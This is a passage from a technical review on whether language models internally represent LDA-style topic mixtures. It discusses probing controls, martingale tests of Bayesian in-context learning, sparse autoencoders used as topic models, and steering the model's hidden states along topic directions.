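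In the two-topic example, the posterior mean after "a a b" is 0.700 and the posterior variance is 0.054. The table shows how a perfect probe for the posterior mean would score in this context.

| Target | Squared error in θ | Chance of naming the target's larger topic |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0 | 100% |
| True mixture | 0.054 | 80% |
| One posterior sample | 0.054 | 80% |

So a perfect probe would seem to fail in a fifth of such documents if the target were the true mixture or a sample. Training the probe on samples does little harm, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the target, so the best prediction is still the posterior mean. For testing, it would be better to average many samples per document, which approximates the posterior mean well.

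On real text, LDA's posterior variance is probably too small. LDA treats each word as independent evidence about θ, but the tenth mention of a town's name adds almost no information about the article's subject. Two samples from the posterior may therefore be very similar even when the topic mixture is quite uncertain.

### How much LDA fits differ

Refitting LDA can also produce different topics. *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (2016) compares two fits of 40 topics to posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. For 25 of the topics, at most 55% of the top nine words appeared in the closest topic from the other fit. Changing only the order of the input documents can cause differences like this. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017), both the top words and the grouping of documents varied across 100 fits to a news collection with seven topics.

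Similar results from repeated fits don't show that the topics are right, either. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 collections from each of several known sets of ten topics and fitted LDA 50 times to each collection. The fits generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. One likely reason is that all fits to a collection use the same random sample, so if a word happens to occur too often in documents on one topic, every fit will contain the same error.

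To measure agreement between fits, an experimenter must first match their topics, since topic 3 in one fit may be topic 11 in another. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. *Visualizing Topic Uncertainty in Topic Modelling* (2023) recommends it when the true topics are available as a reference. Magsarjav and colleagues used a faster greedy method and found little difference in preliminary tests. Fits with different numbers of topics have no one-to-one pairing, but a linear probe from one fit's mixtures to the other's would show how much they have in common.

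Disagreement between LDA fits limits how strongly any result can support the identity claim, that the network's topics are LDA's topics. If two fits agree on the largest topic in only 70% of documents, "LDA's topics" are not defined precisely enough for a network to match them much more closely than that. A probe's accuracy can still exceed 70%, because the probe trains on one fit and can learn that fit's topics. If a probe predicted each fit better than the fits predicted one another, that would support the view that the network holds general information about subject matter rather than LDA's particular topics.

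Repeating the inference with the topics held fixed gives bounds on the best accuracy that a probe trained on one fit can reach. Let A be the share of documents in which two independent posterior samples have the same largest topic. The best possible accuracy against one sample then lies between A and √A. In the "a a b" example, two samples agree 68% of the time, so the bounds are 68% and 82%, and the exact limit is 80%.

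The choice of topic model matters too. Yang and colleagues found inconsistent rankings when they compared models by topic coherence and by how well their mixtures classify documents, so no single model is clearly the right target. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018) offers a partial solution. It clusters the 400 topics from 20 fits of 20 topics each into 20 groups and gives each group a stability score. A probing study could report results separately for stable and unstable topics. If the network represents real subjects, the probe should do better on the stable topics.

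On 20 Newsgroups, Magsarjav and colleagues found that each topic's top ten words were most repeatable at around 20 topics. This somewhat supports using 20 topics for that collection, although the full topic-word distributions showed no such pattern.

### Scoring between a floor and a ceiling

Once a study has measured a floor and a ceiling, it can report

(accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, a probe on a trained network correctly identifies the largest of 20 topics in 62% of documents. Always guessing the most common topic is correct in 18%, and a probe on an untrained network is correct in 28%. Two posterior samples agree on the largest topic in 64% of documents, so the best possible accuracy is between 64% and 80%.

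| Floor | Ceiling | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, uniform guessing | 100% | 60% |
| 18%, most common topic | 100% | 54% |
| 28%, untrained network | 100% | 47% |
| 28%, untrained network | 80% | 65% |
| 28%, untrained network | 64% | 94% |

The same 62% could mean that the trained network achieves about half of the possible gain or nearly all of it, depending mostly on the ceiling. An experimenter can narrow the range using only repeated LDA inference, by drawing many samples for each document and counting how often the most frequent top topic ranks first.

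Normalised scores also make it easier to compare collections whose floors and ceilings differ, such as long Wikipedia articles and short newsgroup posts.

### Shuffling the words

Shuffling the words in a document leaves their counts unchanged, so LDA's posterior on θ stays the same. If the probe decodes an estimate of that posterior, the decoded mixture should hardly change. This is a fair test for a network trained on LDA documents, since a shuffled document is as probable under LDA as the original.

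With natural text, the result is harder to interpret. A stable mixture is consistent with a topic representation, but an average of arbitrary word vectors would be just as stable. A large change might mean that the network infers the subject from whole sentences, or only that it processes scrambled text badly. Shuffling in stages helps, starting with the order of the sentences, then the words within each sentence, and finally all the words. Reordering sentences leaves the grammar within them intact, so a large change at that stage would be the strongest evidence that the probe is reading something other than a document-wide topic mixture. When the probe reads the last token, that token should stay in place so that a different final word can't cause the change.

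Earlier shuffling studies measured performance on standard language tasks rather than topic mixtures. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, review several that found models surprisingly insensitive to word order. One explanation they discuss is that the models solve much of these tasks using word co-occurrence and topic. They also cite evidence that models trained on shuffled text still encode some word-order information, so stability under shuffling doesn't show that a network ignores order.

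### Topic in probes for other properties

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher tested how much BERT and RoBERTa rely on topic when probed for other properties. The main task was to distinguish idioms ("blow our own trumpet") from literal uses (an angel "blowing a yellow trumpet"). They conclude that the models do this mainly by encoding topic, although intermediate layers also contain other information. Across a range of probing tasks, those that depended least on topic tended to be the hardest for the models.

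The finding supports the view that topic is easy to read from hidden states, but a probe for topics can exploit other properties in the same way. A newsgroup on cryptography may also differ from one on hockey in sentence length, formality and regular contributors. A probe that detected a regular contributor's style would often predict the right topic. Testing the probe on posts by people who don't appear in its training data would reduce this problem.

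### A test protocol

The table lists these controls. The first row tests the decoding claim, and the others help separate what the network learned from what comes from the probe or the word counts. None of them tests whether the network uses θ to predict words, which requires intervening on its hidden states.

| Step | Synthetic LDA documents | Natural text | Result that counts against the claim |
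|---|---|---|---|
| Set a floor and a ceiling | Most common topic and untrained networks; posterior mean under the true topics | The same floors; repeated inference for several LDA fits | The trained network scores no higher than the floor |
| Compare with words alone | Random word vectors of the same size | The same, plus the network's input embeddings | The baseline scores as well as the hidden states |
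| Withhold words | Train on half the vocabulary and test on the other half | Mask topical words, with equal masking in all documents | Accuracy on the withheld words falls to chance |
| Decode control topics | Topics from a different topic model | LDA topics with their words scrambled | Control topics are as easy to decode as the real ones |
| Reduce the probe's training data | From 1,000 documents down to 10 | From 10,000 documents down to 100 | The untrained network keeps up at every size |
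| Shuffle the document | All words | Sentences first, then words | Mixtures change much more than repeated inference would explain |
| Predict unread text | Compare with the posterior mean from the counts | Second half of the article, with first-half counts as the baseline | Synthetic: the probe falls far short of the posterior mean. Natural: the hidden state adds nothing to the counts |

A failure at one step supports only a limited conclusion. For example, if the network's input embeddings do as well as its final layer, the network may still have learned topics, but only as similarities between words. If hidden states add nothing to word counts on unread text, that is evidence against the network capturing the subject better than LDA does, but not against it encoding LDA's mixture.

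The test set also has to be large enough. With 2,000 documents, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, small enough to make most of the differences that matter here detectable. Apart from the synthetic documents, every step works with existing pretrained networks, so a researcher could run nearly all of the natural-text column with little compute beyond what it takes to fit LDA and train linear probes.

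## Whether model outputs behave like Bayesian inference on exchangeable data

Language models should represent topics if they infer hidden variables as a Bayesian would. Researchers can test whether they do from a model's outputs alone, without a probe. The main evidence in favour comes from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The evidence against is that, on lists whose order carries no information, pretrained models make predictions that an exact Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data could not make.

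### In-context learning as inference of a hidden task

Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this ability to pretraining on long documents. In this theory, every pretraining document has a hidden concept θ, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model that generates the words. If the concept is "biography", for example, a nationality tends to follow a name. To predict well, a model has to average over the posterior on θ, as it would under LDA, and it does the same when given a prompt.

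A prompt is an unusual document, though, because biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most probable answer converges to the correct one as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory using 1,000 synthetic documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer answered correctly 60% of the time, a 16-layer transformer 85% and an LSTM 96%. The LSTM was more accurate than the 16-layer transformer despite a slightly higher validation loss (1.35 against 1.33), so overall loss is a poor guide to how well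 a network infers the concept.

In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when the transitions between tokens were random. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, much as Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers that stored topics did badly on documents from unfamiliar topics.

Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orderings of the same four examples. This may still be consistent with Bayesian inference. The training documents come from hidden Markov models, in which order matters, so even an exact predictor for them could give different answers when the examples are reordered.

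*Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to real models. An earlier workshop version was called *Large Language Models Are Implicitly Topic Models*, but its "topic" is a task and its format rather than a document's subject. For example, when the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the hidden variable is the sorting task, which is the same for an entry about a river as for one about a company.

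They use the hidden variable to choose good examples for a prompt:

1. Add ten new tokens to the vocabulary for each task, and train only their embeddings, so that a frozen GPT-2 solves the task when the tokens accompany the input. These tokens stand for the task's θ.
2. Give the model each of 100 candidate examples and compute how probable the new tokens are afterwards. By Bayes' rule, a high probability marks an example that points clearly to the task.
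3. Put the four highest-scoring examples in the prompt.

Examples chosen with GPT-2 raised the average accuracy of eight GPT models across eight classification datasets by 12.5%, in relative terms, compared with randomly chosen examples. On mathematical word problems, examples chosen with Llama 2 raised the accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter version from 11.4% to 19.3%. They also raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%, or about nine more correct answers on the 200 test questions.

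When Wang and colleagues replaced the trained tokens with random ones, the advantage over random selection disappeared, so the trained tokens carry information about the task. The method is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference, because it uses a single value of θ for each task and doesn't test whether the model's uncertainty about θ is correct. Scoring examples by how typical they are of their task might help just as much, regardless of how the model works internally.

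### The martingale property

A stricter test uses a property of every exchangeable source. If order is irrelevant, any given word must be as probable two positions ahead as in the next position. Its probability two positions ahead is the average of the model's predictions for it after each possible next word. That average must therefore equal the model's prediction for the next position. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

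The two-topic example satisfies it. Before any words, "a" has a probability of 0.25, and the next word changes this as follows.

| Next word | Probability of that word | Probability of "a" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is again 0.25, so each new word moves the prediction but the expected change is zero. If the average had been 0.27, the model would, on average, have become more confident in "a" by generating text, without any new evidence.

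The property makes sense only for data whose order doesn't matter. A perfect predictor of English would constantly fail the test, because "York" is far more likely right after "New" than one word later. A failure therefore shows that the model isn't treating the data as exchangeable, but the model could still be doing Bayesian inference about a source in which order matters, such as Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov models.

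### Tests on pretrained models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They put a list of independent observations in the prompt and let the model extend it many times. They then checked whether the average value stayed the same along each continuation, and whether the statistical relationship between one generated value and a later one was the same however far apart they were. For each check, they computed the range of results expected from a standard Bayesian model generating lists of the same length.

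| Data in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses (0 or 1) | 25 | Mostly within the expected range; GPT-4 is the main exception |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 | More frequent failures |
| 100 numbers from a Gaussian | 50 | Clear failures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients, described in words | 40 | Failures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank as the prompt grew. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to that rate. On the coin tosses, GPT-3 also passed the martingale checks more often than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 passed them more often than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain this, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had received it.

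The failures on long continuations are the least surprising because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of error at each step adds up. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 items and 63% over 100. The failures on short continuations of Gaussian numbers are harder to dismiss.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That is fair if the hypothesis is that these models predict exchangeable data exactly like a Bayesian who knows that the order is irrelevant. But a model given 50 numbers may not treat their order as irrelevant. Most lists in its training text had some order, and a Bayesian who allowed for a possible trend could fail the same checks.

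More recent work suggests some of the drift is temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous list. The average probabilities of the answers shifted over roughly the first five entries and then settled. Starting the list with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the shift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't establish it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

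### How much the order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers violate exchangeability and ask how much this worsens the models' predictions. They prove that, for a list whose order doesn't matter, the average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor has two parts. One is the excess loss of the model's predictions after averaging them over all orderings. The other is the extra loss from using a single ordering instead of that average.

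Suppose the correct probability of "1" is 0.6, and the model gives 0.5 for one ordering of the evidence and 0.7 for the other. The average is 0.6, so the first part is zero and the model is Bayesian "in expectation". But the model is wrong for each ordering, so the second part is 0.031 bits per prediction.

After 256 observations, Qwen2.5 models had the following excess loss relative to a Bayesian predictor. These figures use predictions mixed with a uniform distribution at 1% weight, which keeps very small probabilities from dominating the loss.

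| Data | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

If coins' biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 50% would give an excess of 0.28 bits, so a model with an excess of 0.020 bits has learned most of what the data reveal. Its predictions could still have noticeable order effects, because when the correct probability is 0.6, an error of about eight percentage points in either direction would produce an excess of 0.020 bits.

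The Bayesian predictor in this comparison adds one half to the count of each symbol and turns the results into proportions. Chlon and colleagues show that, after a few observations, the models' predictions are much closer to this rule than to the raw frequencies, which assign unseen symbols zero probability. They could not consistently distinguish the models' predictions from those of add-one smoothing, the counting rule in Cagnetta and Christensen's study. The hidden variable here is a list of symbol probabilities, so the comparison does not test whether a model can break such a list down into topics.

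Order sensitivity seems to come from positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Small transformers trained on coin tosses without positional encoding gave the same predictions for every ordering, up to rounding error. With any of four common encodings, predictions depended slightly on order. Among the orderings of 200 tosses that Chlon and colleagues sampled, the worst one worsened predictions by at most 0.01 bits per toss. In Qwen2.5, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variance between orderings by a factor of 21 but made predictions slightly worse.

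The increase in loss from order sensitivity is not always small. On multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples lowered the loss by only 0.002 nats. But when the prompt contained passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging over their orderings lowered the loss by about 0.01 nats per token for Llama 3.1 and about 0.10 for Qwen2.5.

### Networks built or trained for exchangeable data

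Several groups have made the next prediction the same for every ordering of the context by changing the attention pattern so that all observations in the context can attend to one another. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* that this does not make the network's predictions exchangeable.

Their counterexample has three binary observations. The first two are independent, and each is 0 with probability 1/3. The probability that the third is 0 equals the average of the first two. Swapping the first two doesn't change this probability, so the prediction doesn't depend on the order of the context. But if the first observation is 1, the second is 0 with probability 1/3, while the third is 0 with probability 5/6, averaging over the second, so the martingale property fails.

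On synthetic regression data, an ordinary left-to-right transformer predicted about as well as the order-invariant design on sequences of the length used in training, and about 10% better on longer ones. It also needed up to 20% less training.

Ordinary transformers can come close to Bayesian behaviour when all their training data are exchangeable. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained one on sequences of coin tosses, with each sequence's bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They let it generate many long continuations of the same prompt and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. In an exchangeable source, that share converges to the hidden bias, so its distribution across continuations shows the posterior implied by the model's predictions. This distribution closely matched the exact posterior after a prompt of 5 ones and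 27 zeros, and it matched the prior when the prompt was empty.

A sensitive enough test finds departures from Bayesian inference even in specially trained networks. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that choose repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards, based on their past choices and rewards. Earlier theory held that, under ideal conditions, such a network performs posterior sampling, which means drawing one set of average rewards from the posterior and picking the option with the highest average reward in that set.

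In the simplest of these problems, the posterior depends only on how often the network chose each option and the total reward from each. Chen and colleagues changed the history while preserving those totals, by sorting it by reward or replacing the individual rewards. The networks' choice probabilities changed systematically in every test. The martingale property also failed in almost every case. For a version trained to predict the next choice and reward, 78 of 80 tests rejected the property, although that network earned nearly as much reward as true posterior sampling in one type of problem.

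They also tried an order-invariant design. Sorting then had no effect, as the design guarantees, but the networks still failed all the replaced-reward and martingale tests. This agrees with Mittal and colleagues' counterexample.

The tests reject strongly, with many p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but this doesn't show that the errors are large, because each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small departures. Sorted histories are also extremely rare in training, so training did little to correct the networks' responses to them.

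### What a failed test implies for topics

A model that fails these tests is not an exact Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data, so de Finetti's theorem does not guarantee that its predictions correspond to a prior and a posterior on some hidden quantity. Since pretrained models fail even on lists of independent numbers, the theorem alone does not imply that they have a posterior over topics.

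Failing the martingale test doesn't show that topic information is missing from the hidden states. Suppose a predictor computes the exact posterior mean of the topic mixture θ in the two-topic example, but gives 5% of its probability to repeating the last word and divides the other 95% correctly. After "a", it predicts another "a" with probability 0.316, but its probability of "a" for the following word, averaged over its predictions for the next one, is 0.283. The test requires these to be equal, so the predictor fails, yet a probe could still recover the posterior mean perfectly.

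Passing the test wouldn't show that a model has learned topics either, because add-one smoothing satisfies the martingale property exactly without using topics.

Chlon and colleagues provide direct evidence that a model can fail exact exchangeability and still keep the relevant information. A linear probe on Qwen2.5 explained 90% of the variance in how often a symbol had appeared so far. They then copied the part of the hidden state that carries the counts from one prompt into a prompt with different counts. In the coin-toss task, this moved the output 85% to 88% of the way to the prediction for the first prompt, while copying random directions had almost no effect. So the model uses its record of the counts, even though its predictions also depend on the order of the symbols. The experiment tested only symbol counts, so showing the same for topics would require a separate intervention.

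Qwen2.5's small excess loss doesn't show whether its outputs match Bayesian inference over topics. The excess is 0.020 bits (0.014 nats), about as much as ignoring topics adds to the loss after "a a b" in the two-topic example (0.016 nats).

Aswadi and colleagues' method would allow a more specific test on a transformer trained on LDA documents. An experimenter could generate long continuations of a context and use the known topics to convert the word frequencies in each one into a value of θ. In the two-topic example, the values should have a variance of 0.074 after "a d" and 0.082 after "b c". A few thousand continuations of each context would be enough to tell whether the network's predictions reflect that difference in uncertainty.

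## Finding and changing topics inside a model without LDA as the target

A probe trained on LDA's mixtures can only produce results in terms of LDA's topics. To derive topics from the language model itself, researchers have clustered its hidden states, broken them into reusable parts, or compressed its predictions, and then checked whether the results look like topics. In one study, they also changed the hidden states along the topics they had found, a first step in testing whether the model uses them.

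### Clustering hidden states, 2020 to 2022

*Tired of Topic Models?* (2020) gives each word in the vocabulary one vector, clusters the vectors, and treats each cluster as a topic. *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (Thompson and Mimno, 2020) instead clusters each occurrence of a word separately, so "metal" can join one cluster in an article on chemistry and another in an article on music. The output has the same form as a Gibbs sampling state for LDA, with each word occurrence assigned to one topic.

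With 50 or 100 clusters, BERT's clusters were about as coherent as LDA's topics, and with 500 they were more coherent, judged by how often their top words appeared close together in New York Times articles. RoBERTa's clusters were poor, and so were those from GPT-2's last layer, although those from the two layers below it were much better. Vectors in GPT-2's last layer nearly all point in the same direction, which hides the differences that clustering relies on. A linear probe can ignore a shared direction, so Zhang and colleagues could still decode LDA's topics from GPT-2.

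Talebpour, Garcia Seco de Herrera and Jameel (2023), in *Topics in Contextualised Attention Embeddings*, clustered words by their attention weights in BERT and concluded that attention plays a key role in forming such clusters. *Topic Discovery via Latent Space Clustering of Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2022) objects that clusters of averaged BERT vectors barely match LDA, even with heuristic reweighting of words. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) notes that some clustering methods produce topics but not each document's topic mixture, which is the quantity at issue here.

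### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector, such as a hidden state h, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ

The directions wᵢ are called features, and b is a constant vector. For any one input, most of the activations aᵢ are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, without using labels or a topic model. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually show another language model the passages where the feature is most active and ask for a short description.

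Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that this training objective follows from a relative of LDA. Their model generates an embedding, a single vector for a whole document, as follows:

1. Draw a topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the number of contributions to the embedding.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ, then a direction close to that topic's average direction μₖ, and multiply it by a random positive strength.
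4. Add up the contributions and some Gaussian noise.

Contributions play the role that words play in LDA. Given the topic proportions θ, the average embedding is a weighted sum of topic directions, just as LDA's word probabilities are a weighted sum of its topics.

Girrbach and Akata then assume that the contributions are numerous and tiny, that those from one topic all share its direction, and that the topics' total strengths are independent. The embedding x becomes Σₖ aₖμₖ plus noise, where aₖ is the overall strength s multiplied by θₖ. With a uniform prior on θ and an exponential prior on s, finding the most probable θ and s means minimising

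‖x − Σₖ aₖμₖ‖² / (2σ²) + c Σₖ aₖ

where σ² is the variance of the noise and c the rate of the exponential prior. This is the loss of a standard sparse autoencoder with non-negative activations. Dividing each activation by their sum gives an estimate of θ.

One step in the derivation is weaker than the title suggests, because it requires conflicting values of κ, which controls how closely a document's realised topic shares follow θ. Replacing those shares with θ requires a large κ, but the derivation gives the standard loss only at κ = 1. For a document split equally between two topics, the standard deviation of each realised share is 0.35 at κ = 1 and 0.05 at κ = 100. But at κ = 100 the loss also gains a term of −99 log s, which standard sparse autoencoders lack.

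Even an exact derivation would show only that sparse autoencoders suit data of this kind, not that a model's activations are such data. Similarly, least squares is the best fit when noise is Gaussian, but that doesn't show that the noise in a given dataset is Gaussian.

Girrbach and Akata turn features into ordinary topics by learning a word distribution for each feature, then merging similar features until they have the number of topics they want. They tested the method on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, Daily Mail stories and 1.2 million tweets, and compared it with eight neural topic models but not with LDA. A language model rated how well each topic's top words belonged together, from 0 to 100. In a second test, the language model had to pick the one word in six that came from another topic, where guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The table shows the averages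 for their method and three of the stronger baselines.

| Topic model | Intruder found, 50 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Intruder found, 500 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 54% | 77 | 40% | 71 |
| TSCTM | 45% | 70 | 22% | 18 |
| CombinedTM | 41% | 70 | 32% | 51 |
| AVITM | 39% | 69 | 31% | 60 |

The autoencoder's topics are clearly more coherent, especially when there are many of them. Its topic proportions are less convincing. A language model judged topics marked as active to be relevant to the document only 38% of the time, although the best baseline scored 29%. Girrbach and Akata note that active topics are often broad and that activation strength doesn't always match a topic's importance.

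The vectors also come from Granite-R2, a model that embeds whole passages, rather than from the hidden states of a next-token predictor. The same method found coherent topics in embeddings of photographs. Its success therefore provides little evidence about next-token prediction in particular.

### Running LDA on internal features

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, studied the next-token predictor Gemma 2 9B. They took about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's tenth layer and counted how many tokens in each document strongly activated each feature. They then ran LDA on these counts instead of word counts. In this "mechanistic LDA", each document has a mixture of topics θ, and each topic is a distribution over features. They adapted two other topic models in the same way: ETM, which represents topics as vectors, and BERTopic,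 which clusters documents.

Zheng and colleagues used a language model to discard the features about grammar, formatting, programming and mathematics. They also dropped very common features, which left about 8,750. Without this filtering, the topic models did badly. Many of Gemma's features therefore represent something other than subject matter, and researchers have to decide which ones count as topics.

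To compare topics made of words with topics made of features, they showed GPT-4.1 a document and the main topics that two models assigned to it, and asked which set described the document better. They converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The table gives the ratings when each topic was shown as a one-sentence summary, so that both kinds had the same form. The last column is calculated from the difference in ratings.

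| Collection | Words per document | LDA | Mechanistic LDA | Expected wins for mechanistic LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 982 | 1551 | 1628 | 61% |
| Short stories | 206 | 1439 | 1674 | 79% |
| Summaries of US bills | 105 | 1578 | 1638 | 59% |
| Poems | 77 | 1522 | 1536 | 52% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 74 | 1514 | 1614 | 64% |
| Yelp reviews | 46 | 1627 | 1621 | 49% |
| News items | 16 | 1489 | 1590 | 64% |
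| Reddit comments | 7 | 1452 | 1630 | 74% |

The mechanistic versions of LDA and ETM also beat the two other baselines, FASTopic and a Dirichlet autoencoder, on every collection. The mechanistic BERTopic beat them on all but the bills and the news items, where it lost to both. In a separate study of Wikipedia articles and poems, 68 people ranked the models in much the same order as GPT-4.1, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95.

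The overlap between the two sets of topics is better evidence of whether the network's topics are LDA's than the judge's preference is. Zheng and colleagues paired the mechanistic topics with LDA topics and correlated their proportions across documents. More than 70% of the mechanistic topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with their LDA partner on Wikipedia and the bills, but almost none did on the poems and Reddit comments.

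The Wikipedia result is some of the best evidence that LDA's topics resemble divisions already present in a language model, since nobody fitted the autoencoder's features to LDA on words. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. LDA fits are unstable, so the natural benchmark would be the same correlation computed between two LDA fits on words. The low overlap on Reddit comments isn't strong evidence against the claim, because seven words give LDA very little information.

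### Topics from next-word probabilities

Another approach starts from what the model predicts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, trained a topic model to reproduce the next-word probabilities of Llama 3.2 1B. At each position in the text:

1. A small network reads Llama's last hidden state and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution.
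2. A sample from this distribution, after a softmax, becomes the topic mixture θ.
3. The topic model combines its topics according to θ to predict the next word.
4. Training brings this prediction close to Llama's own, while a penalty keeps the distribution of θ close to a prior.

The topic model, ProdLDA, multiplies its topics together, whereas LDA averages them. For an equal mixture of the two topics in the earlier example, LDA gives all four words a probability of 0.25. ProdLDA gives "b" and "c" 0.275 each and "a" and "d" 0.225 each, because multiplying gives more weight to words that are reasonably likely under both topics. The θ in this method is therefore a different quantity from LDA's, and it can change from word to word.

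Li and colleagues tested their method on news items, encyclopedia entries and government reports, limiting the vocabulary to the 2,000 most frequent words. GPT-4o rated the topics' coherence on a scale from 1 to 3. With 50 topics, their method scored 2.74 on news, 2.78 on encyclopedia entries and 2.80 on reports, compared with 1.86, 2.10 and 2.62 for LDA. On encyclopedia entries, the best of the other four baselines scored 2.76 with 50 topics and slightly higher than their method with 100.

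The topics differ in kind from LDA's. The film topic consists of "crime, drama, thriller, romance, comedy, suspense, horror, noir, mystery, fantasy", whereas a standard ProdLDA film topic includes "role", "director" and "cinema". "Director" and "comedy" occur in the same articles, but they can't replace one another in a sentence the way genre names can. A language model gives higher next-word probabilities to words that fit the same gap, so a method that compresses these probabilities mixes subject matter with grammar.

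These topics still carry useful information about a document. Li and colleagues used them to pick similar examples for a prompt that asked Llama to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. Accuracy was 74% when they matched examples by 100 topic proportions, 66% by the full next-token probabilities, and 53% by hidden states, which was about the same as with no examples.

The same group's *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* asks the language model for one word that captures the document's theme, instead of using ordinary text prediction, and trains the topic model on the answer probabilities. For a newsgroup post about a hockey trade, "hockey" receives high probability even though the word doesn't appear in the post.

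The paper compares the topics with human labels using purity. It groups documents by their largest topic, and purity is the share of documents whose label is the most common one in their group. The table gives averages over 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics. The last four rows use Llama 3.2 1B as the language model and vary ProdLDA's input and what it learns to reproduce.

| Topic model | 20 Newsgroups | Tweets | Stack Overflow |
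|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 30% | 44% | 17% |
| Separate text encoder in, word counts out | 40% | 57% | 31% |
| Llama's hidden states in, word counts out | 44% | 61% | 34% |
| Separate text encoder in, predicted words out | 55% | 72% | 47% |
| Llama's hidden states in, predicted words out | 56% | 78% | 70% |

Most of the improvement comes from the predicted words. On newsgroup posts, a separate encoder works almost as well as Llama's hidden states. The rows with word counts also use a different loss, but that change alone lowers the score by only 2 to 6 points.

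These results establish that a small language model can name a document's theme when prompted, but not that it tracks the theme while predicting ordinary text. Purity varied about five times as much between prompts as between random seeds, presumably because different wording directs the model to different aspects of a document.

### Coherent topics without a topic mixture

These methods always find a mixture, whatever the network does internally, because each fits a fixed number of topics or clusters to its input, and those that give proportions scale them to sum to one. Coherence scores measure whether the words or features in a topic belong together. They can show that the network contains useful features for describing subject matter, but not that it combines them into a posterior over θ.

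Similarities between individual words could explain much of the coherence. When Li and colleagues built their topic model on hidden states from Llama's second layer instead of its last, the coherence rating on news fell only from 2.74 to 2.64, so the topics were almost as coherent before most of the network's computation. Training on text gives "storm" and "hurricane" similar representations, and a topic model can use that similarity even if the network infers nothing about the document as a whole. Testing whether the network uses its topic features requires changing them.

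### Adding a topic direction

Zheng and colleagues built a steering vector for each mechanistic topic by adding up the directions of its features, weighted by their importance in the topic, and scaling the sum to length one. At every layer and token, they removed the hidden state's component along this vector, then added the vector multiplied by a chosen number λ.

With the prompt "A text about" and a topic about college and professional sports, Gemma generated text about local customs at λ = 10 and the coronavirus at λ = 20. It generated text about the 2018 NBA draft at λ = 30 and a college basketball player at λ = 50.

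A larger test used a language model to pick the text that best matched the topic from equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts. The table's second column shows how often it picked a steered text, which would be 50% if steering did nothing. The other columns give the original model's perplexity on the generated texts, a measure of how unnatural they are under that model's probabilities.

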